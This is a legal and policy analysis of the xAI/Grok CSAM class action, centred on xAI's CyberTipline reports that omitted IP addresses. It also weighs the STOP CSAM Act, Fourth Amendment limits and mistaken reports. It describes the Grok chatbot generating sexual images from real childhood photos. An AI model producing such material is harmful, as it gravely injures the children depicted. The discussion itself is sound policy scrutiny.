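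If she sued over the unanswered requests, she could claim for a shorter period of harm. If the detective in the example had served a subpoena on 17 February with a two-week deadline, the company could lawfully have waited until 3 March. The detective would then have needed to get the subscriber's name from the internet provider and obtain a search warrant. By the time police had both, only a week of harm might have been left to prevent.

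The company could also have prevented the 200 new images by closing the man's account on 10 February, and the open account caused them more directly than the missing address did. This would not necessarily excuse the company for leaving out the address, because the test for causation in California is whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and a harm can have more than one such factor.

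The delay in the real case seems to have been fairly short. Ars Technica reports that the police investigation of the stepfather ended in March, so at most about eight weeks passed between xAI's report and the search. The unanswered requests that held up the police therefore almost certainly came before Fernández wrote to the Senate in April.

The number of images is only a rough guide to the harm, because the stepfather's first trade of an image would have done more harm than any later one. A jury would also have trouble dividing Jane Doe 4's distress between the images made or traded during the delay and the thousands before it. The fixed sum under Masha's Law would avoid that problem, so her age when Grok made the images could matter a great deal.

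### Punitive damages and public nuisance

The missing address might help Jane Doe 4 most in seeking punitive damages, which she could ask for only if she won another claim. For claims under California law, she would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. When the defendant is a company, a senior person must have committed or approved the misconduct. A decision by senior managers to keep sending poor reports after NCMEC had complained might meet that standard, but an unread email from a detective would not. NCMEC's escalation to X Corp. makes it more likely that senior people knew about the complaints. In its defense, xAI could point to the old reports that it had corrected by January.

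Public nuisance is the claim that best fits a pattern of poor reporting. The plaintiffs have to show that xAI unreasonably interfered with a right everyone shares and that they suffered a particular injury of their own. They could argue that the public is less safe when police receive thousands of reports they can't use. In the original complaint, however, they based this claim on Grok making and spreading the images. Martin told Michigan Public that the plaintiffs wanted "to put these guardrails in place", which also suggests they are more interested in changing Grok than in changing xAI's reports.

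A court could in principle order xAI to do both. xAI would probably cite a California rule that nothing done under a statute's express authority is a nuisance, and argue that section 2258A expressly lets it decide what to include.

### Jane Doe 4 and the class

The proposed class against xAI covers everyone in the United States whose real childhood images were turned into sexual content with Grok. Before the plaintiffs can seek damages together, a judge must find that the questions they share outweigh the individual ones. The missing address would be a poor shared question because detectives have probably never asked xAI for anything in most class members' cases, and the effect of a missing address depends on the dates, requests and other leads in each case. None of the ten common questions in the original complaint concerned reports to NCMEC or requests from police.

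A narrower group might work better. If a software fault removed the IP addresses from a whole batch of reports, the victims in those cases could use the same evidence to prove the omission, but each would still need separate evidence of the harm it caused them.

Jane Doe 4's case could be more useful for proving what xAI knew about Grok. Two of the common questions are whether xAI knew that Grok could make CSAM and whether it knew that people were using it for that. Each report xAI sent about a Grok user is evidence that it knew about at least that user. xAI has boasted about the number of its reports, but the plaintiffs can use that number to argue that it knew how widespread the problem was and kept selling the product. Section 2258B restricts claims about how a company reports, but it doesn't obviously stop plaintiffs from using the reports as evidence in a claim about Grok's design.

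The allegation that xAI withheld the IP address could also persuade a jury that the company was reckless about child safety in general. xAI would presumably ask the judge to exclude it from a trial about Grok's design, arguing that it would make jurors angry without helping them decide whether the product was defective.

### The case in December 2026

No ruling on the plaintiffs' legal claims seems to have become public by early December 2026. The latest item in the case news from Lieff Cabraser (2026) is about a television appearance in late July. In April, AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) listed no judge, no answer from xAI and no motion to dismiss. It did list the plaintiffs' request to link the case to an earlier one so that the same judge might hear both. xAI may since have asked for dismissal, because it would normally have had to respond to the July complaint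 within weeks, although parties often agree to a later date.

xAI's approach is easier to see in the separate deepfake class action, which Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José refused to move or pause in September. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026), xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had accepted terms requiring them to sue in northern Texas when they clicked "Got it" on a notice from X. It based its request for a pause on related criminal proceedings. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to alter childhood images of her.

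xAI would have more trouble making the Texas argument against Jane Doe 4 unless she also uses X, because terms her stepfather accepted would not normally bind her. There is no longer a criminal case against him that could justify a pause. But CyberScoop reports that prosecutors charged the man accused of making images of Jane Doe 5, so xAI could ask for a pause on that ground if his case is still open.

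## Whether AI companies should have to identify suspects

Federal law let xAI decide whether its report about Jane Doe 4 included an IP address. Congress could require companies to include one, and NCMEC has asked it to. Most of the argument so far has been about social networks and messaging apps, but a new rule would cover any AI company that has to report CSAM.

### Three positions on identifying users

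In *Testimony of Michelle DeLaune* (2025), NCMEC's president listed "reliance on purely voluntary initiatives" among the failures harming American children. DeLaune asked the Senate for a law requiring companies to send "timely, substantive reports". In one case she described, a platform reported that someone was blackmailing a child, who was talking about suicide. Police later told NCMEC that they could not find the child because the platform had sent so little information. NCMEC also quotes an abuse survivor who works as a teacher and must fill in "an extensive form" or speak to someone directly when they suspect abuse. The survivor thinks online platforms should have a similar duty.

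NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, wants companies to decide what their reports contain. It urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to reject the main reform bill, arguing that companies already "go beyond these requirements" by looking for CSAM and reporting it when the law might not require it. NetChoice also says police investigate less than 1% of companies' reports because they lack capacity. That figure is hard to reconcile with the much higher arrest rates that Grossman and colleagues found, unless NetChoice was counting reports about users abroad. If police do lack capacity, that is a reason to want better reports, since complete ones take less time to investigate.

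Meta (2026) gave Grassley an example of how the voluntary system can work. It said it had launched or advanced more than 100 technical improvements to its child safety reporting since May 2024, many of them after feedback from NCMEC and the police. It also said that a coding error at NCMEC, unrelated to the content of Meta's reports, had been sending low-priority reports straight to the task forces, and that fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching them by about 45%.

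The third position is that companies should identify users only when police ask, or only when police have legal process. Without naming anyone, NCMEC attributes this view to "some online platforms and advocates for user privacy", who want detailed disclosures made "on a case-by-case basis upon request from law enforcement" or under a subpoena or court order. xAI's rules for police requests come close to this position, but the company now volunteers identifying details in its reports to NCMEC. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, has long pressed companies to demand a warrant before they give police the contents of users' messages. Its main objection to the reform bill concerns encryption, not IP addresses.

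Requiring legal process helps protect people from being identified because of a software error, since an officer must first look at the case and decide to pursue it. But police can often get an IP address with a subpoena that no judge has seen, so the protection is weaker than it sounds. The process also takes time, and internet providers may delete their logs in the meantime.

### What companies did when they had the choice

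Critics of the voluntary system can point to 2025 figures from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Almost none of the reports from Amazon AI Services or Grindr contained a usable location, and neither did any of the 2,838 from Invoke AI, which made image-generation software.

Amazon is the weakest example of the three, although it sent the most reports. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that the reports came from scanning public web data before using it to train AI models. No customer was involved, so a law requiring the customer's IP address would have made no difference. Amazon could have sent the web addresses where it found the files, and it later did so for the confirmed CSAM when it had the addresses.

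Invoke AI is a closer comparison with xAI, because an online image generator normally has user accounts and connection logs. But Invoke AI may not have kept such records, and nobody has published an explanation of its reports. Grindr is the clearest case of a company that had useful data and did not send it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grindr had corrected some reports by August 2026 and had promised to add location data to about 54,000 more. NCMEC had earlier described Grindr as "generally unresponsive" when confronted about the problem.

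The overall trend is less clear than these examples suggest. NCMEC publishes the share of reports that contain too little information for it to work out which police force should receive them. The table's numbers are estimates based on NCMEC's figures for 2021 to 2025. The last row excludes Amazon AI Services.

| Period | Reports per year | Share with no identifiable location | Approximate number per year |
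|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 (average) | 32 million | about 4% | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 21 million | more than 8% | 1.7 million |
| 2025 | 21 million | more than 10% | 2.1 million |
| 2025 without Amazon AI Services | 20 million | about 5% | 1 million |

The share more than doubled, but part of the rise came from Meta bundling its reports in 2024, which reduced the total. About half of the unusable reports in 2025 were Amazon's. Without Amazon's, the number of unusable reports was probably lower than in 2021–2023. It is therefore not clear that companies as a whole were getting worse. Still, a million reports a year without a location is a lot, and an average doesn't show how much worse companies like Grindr did.

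The NCMEC figures also include a list of 12 companies that left out the location in more than half of their 2025 reports. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI, Character Technologies and xAI. The similar list that NCMEC gave Grassley did not include xAI, but since xAI is on this one, its absence there is not good evidence that its original reports usually had locations.

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies in his inquiry had "significantly" improved their reports. Discord, for example, had added port numbers, and Snapchat was sending more of the conversations it reported. Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that Grassley achieved this without a new law, by writing letters and publishing the answers.

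He may not deserve all the credit. The Senate Judiciary Committee presented Meta's port numbers and location coordinates as updates to address NCMEC's concerns, but Meta dates them to January and April 2025, about a year before the inquiry. NCMEC had also noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in the early months of 2026. This suggests private feedback was already working at some companies. Nobody has published the share of each company's 2026 reports that contain a location, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

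Public pressure is also hard to apply to every company, and a rule would matter most for those that pressure misses or fails to improve. Hundreds of companies send reports, but Grassley wrote to only eight, which did not include Invoke AI or Character Technologies. Nothing stops a company from getting worse once senators lose interest. The share of Grindr's reports with a location fell from 35% to 4% in a year, and this broke no law. When NCMEC complained to TikTok about irrelevant reports, TikTok replied that it "could not commit to a timeframe" for fixing them.

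### The STOP CSAM Act

The main proposal to make companies identify suspects is the STOP CSAM Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat. The Judiciary Committee's version, *S. 1829* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would require each report to include the suspect's name, address, email address, account identification, IP address, port number and web address. Companies would only have to include details that they hold and that are "reasonably available". They would also have to state whether AI had made or altered each reported image, and send the report within 60 days.

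A company that knowingly left out a required detail would owe the government between $50,000 and $250,000, or three times as much if the omission directly harmed someone. This would close the gap in current law, which punishes companies for failing to report but not for filing inadequate reports.

If the bill had been law in February 2026, xAI would have had to include the stepfather's IP address, provided it was reasonably available. But xAI could have left out the prompts and the images Grok had made. The bill requires a company to include copies and chats only if it found them somewhere public, or if the user or the user's parent or representative supplied them or agreed to their inclusion. Everything else remains at the company's "sole discretion".

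The wording has two weaknesses even for IP addresses. It does not specify which address a company must send, so the one from which a user signed up years ago might be enough. It also makes the date, time and time zone of an upload optional, so a company could send an IP address without a time, which an internet provider could not reliably match to a household. The time would normally be in the same log as the address, so requiring it would add very little work.

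Victims could not collect the penalty for an incomplete report, because only the government could sue for it. A separate part of the bill would let victims sue for their actual losses or $300,000 if a company recklessly hosts CSAM or aids its production. As introduced, the bill would also have let people sue under Masha's Law if CSAM depicted them as a minor, whenever the offence took place. That would help future victims who, like Jane Doe 4, are adults when someone alters their childhood photographs.

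The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2025, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Senator Hawley got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), and it was still there in mid-November (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). The House's defence bill does not contain the part about victims' lawsuits, and the two chambers had not published an agreed text by 5 December (*The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption*, 2026).

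Mullin (2026), who writes for EFF, expected a vote in the week of 7 December. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, he argued that the bill threatens "the privacy and security of anyone who uses encrypted messaging". Press coverage of the defence-bill version has focused on the lawsuits and encryption. The negotiators could keep the provisions on those subjects and drop or change the list of details a report must contain. If the bill fails, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January, without Durbin, who is retiring.

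Other child-safety bills deal with different problems. The James T. Woods Act, which Grassley leads, covers sentencing, sextortion and violent online groups. Another bill, S. 1837, passed the Senate in January 2026 and would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves.

### When a company becomes an agent of the state

A badly drafted reporting law could help suspects escape conviction. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If xAI scans its users' images voluntarily, a defendant generally can't have the results thrown out for lack of a warrant. But if the government requires the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence.

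The Supreme Court applied this idea to private railways in Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989). Federal rules required the railways to give workers drug and alcohol tests after certain accidents, and allowed further tests in other situations. The court held that the Fourth Amendment covered both kinds of test, because the government had strongly encouraged even the optional ones. It upheld the tests as reasonable, but a general search of everyone's private files would be much harder to defend.

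This is a good reason for Congress to keep the clause in section 2258A that says companies need not search for CSAM. Appeals courts have repeatedly held that requiring a company to report what it finds does not turn its voluntary scanning into a government search. The Eighth Circuit did so in United States v. Stevenson (2013), a case involving the email provider AOL.

United States v. Ackerman (2016) complicates this. Walter Ackerman's email had four images attached, and AOL's software matched one of them to a known CSAM file. No one at AOL opened the email or the images before the company sent them all to NCMEC. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and every image, and NCMEC alerted police in Kansas. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that NCMEC was a government entity or at least acted as the government's agent. He concluded that the analyst had carried out a government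 search without a warrant, because the analyst had gone further than AOL's software.

Ackerman still lost, because in 2020 the Tenth Circuit let prosecutors use the evidence on the ground that NCMEC had acted in good faith. But the 2016 decision treats NCMEC as part of the government, at least in the Tenth Circuit, so a law that forces a company to send something to NCMEC forces the company to give it to the state. The decision didn't treat AOL as a government agent, so it is not authority for the view that a reporting law makes companies government agents.

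This probably doesn't matter for an IP address. A company that copies an address from its own log into a report is not searching a user's files, and under Perrine the Fourth Amendment does not protect this kind of record. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in United States v. Rosenow (2022). Banks have also had to report large cash transactions, with the customer's details, for decades. The Supreme Court rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to that rule in 1974.

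Requiring xAI to send private prompts and images to NCMEC would be riskier because courts protect the contents of communications much more strongly than identifying details. Such a law would look like a way to get those contents without a warrant. The STOP CSAM Act mostly avoids this problem by requiring only identifying details, material from public places and material users have agreed to share.

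The plaintiffs' two complaints about the February report therefore raise different constitutional questions. Congress could almost certainly have required xAI to send the IP address. Requiring it to check the rest of the stepfather's account for other illegal images would have been a compulsory search, which the present law avoids. If xAI's software had already flagged those images, xAI would not have needed to search further, but a rule forcing it to hand over private images could still conflict with the Fourth Amendment.

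Defence lawyers would no doubt challenge even a modest rule, arguing that companies become agents of the police when the law dictates what they must report and fines them heavily for leaving it out. They would probably lose on IP addresses. But if they won, prosecutors could have trouble using evidence from companies' voluntary scans in many other cases, so Congress has reason to draft the rule narrowly.

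### Mistaken reports and innocent users

The End OSEAC Coalition, an alliance of child-protection groups, supports the STOP CSAM Act. Its *STOP CSAM Letter* cites the 21 million reports NCMEC received in 2025 and tells Congress that "Each of these reports represents a real child". That is untrue of at least a million of them. After human reviewers checked Amazon's 1,098,047 reports, the company concluded that only 4,376, or about one in 250, were of CSAM, and withdrew the rest.

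Amazon had set its software to flag anything that might match a known file. The company said it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing real cases (The Star, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026). The mistaken reports wasted a lot of NCMEC's time, but they contained no information about users, so they did not accuse anyone by name. The same error rate would have been far more serious at a chatbot company that had to identify its users.

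Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. In a hypothetical example, users send an AI company 100 million image requests, of which 1,000 are for CSAM. The company's classifier catches 99% of the illegal requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags 990 real cases and about 100,000 innocent ones. If the company reported every flag with a name and an IP address, about 99% of the people it identified to NCMEC would have done nothing wrong.

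Mistakes can seriously harm the people who are reported. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin at a nurse's request, for a doctor to examine. Google flagged the photographs and reported him. Police obtained his Google data with a warrant and decided that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. A human had reviewed the images, so human review doesn't prevent every mistake.

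Review would still remove a great many, and Amazon now uses it before reporting material from the public web. An employee's review can also save police from having to get a warrant, which officers in some parts of the country need before opening a file that nobody at the company has viewed. The drawbacks are cost and delay. NCMEC acknowledges that many companies send automated reports cheaply and may think they need human or legal review if they have to disclose more.

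The extra cost seems manageable for large companies. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 1829, STOP CSAM Act of 2025* (2025) estimated that the bill's new duties would cost private companies less than $206 million a year in total. The office expected fuller reports to cost the Justice Department about $4 million over five years for staff and data storage. It did not estimate the cost of wrongly identifying people.

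A duty to hand over data can also encourage companies to collect less of it. The STOP CSAM Act would penalise a company for leaving out an IP address it had, but not for failing to record one. An image generator could copy Amazon's scanning system and keep no information about its users. Big AI companies are unlikely to stop logging connections altogether, because they need the logs for security and to catch people who abuse free accounts, but a small service that advertises its privacy might well stop.

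Congress could respond by making companies keep logs, but they would then have to store data on all their users to catch a few. The European Union required this of phone and internet companies, but its highest court struck down the law in 2014. Companies could also react by searching less for CSAM, since they only have to report what they know about. This is more worrying for AI image generators, because new images are harder to detect than known ones.

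### Answering the police and alerting them

Other AI companies' practices are hard to compare with xAI's because little about them is public. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC which companies had sent it AI-related reports, which had failed to register even after NCMEC contacted them, and how many of the reports about Georgia were actionable (Ossoff, 2026). He requested answers by 22 July, but none seem to have become public.

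OpenAI says it sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. It is not on NCMEC's list of companies that left out the location in more than half of their reports, so at least half of OpenAI's presumably included one. xAI did not meet even that low standard in 2025. The figures don't show how many of OpenAI's reports contained IP addresses or led to arrests.

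OpenAI has also given police data under a warrant. Forbes reported in October 2025 that federal investigators were looking for a man who ran websites for sharing CSAM. He told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, and the investigators got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed them. The prompts were harmless and legal, so OpenAI had no reason to report him, and legal process was the right way to get the data. In Jane Doe 4's case, xAI had already decided that the user's conduct was serious enough to report.

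A duty to answer investigators is also easier to justify than a duty to warn them about users they have never heard of. When police ask about an account, they have already decided that it is worth investigating, so the company only has to check that the request is lawful and look up a record. A company with enough staff can do this quickly. Meta received more than 9,000 emergency requests from US authorities in 2024 and resolved them in an average of 67 minutes.

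A company that alerts the police without being asked must first judge whether someone is dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over conversations about violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It later loosened its criteria for reporting users and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

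With hindsight, OpenAI should have called the police. But it is hard to write a reporting rule that would have covered this user without also covering thousands of novelists, angry teenagers and people who needed a doctor. CSAM is different because possessing it is a crime, so a company can often recognise the offence from the file without predicting what the user will do next. This makes a duty to report CSAM unasked easier to defend than a general duty to report threatening conversations.

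The Wyoming allegation mostly concerns the duty to answer investigators. xAI had alerted NCMEC, but the plaintiffs say it then ignored investigators' follow-up questions. The STOP CSAM Act would have dealt with the missing IP address but not with the alleged failure to respond. Congress could separately require companies to acknowledge police requests about their own CyberTipline reports within a day or two and explain what legal process they need. A company could do this without disclosing anything about the user, and a detective who had sent the wrong kind of request would find out in time to send the right one.
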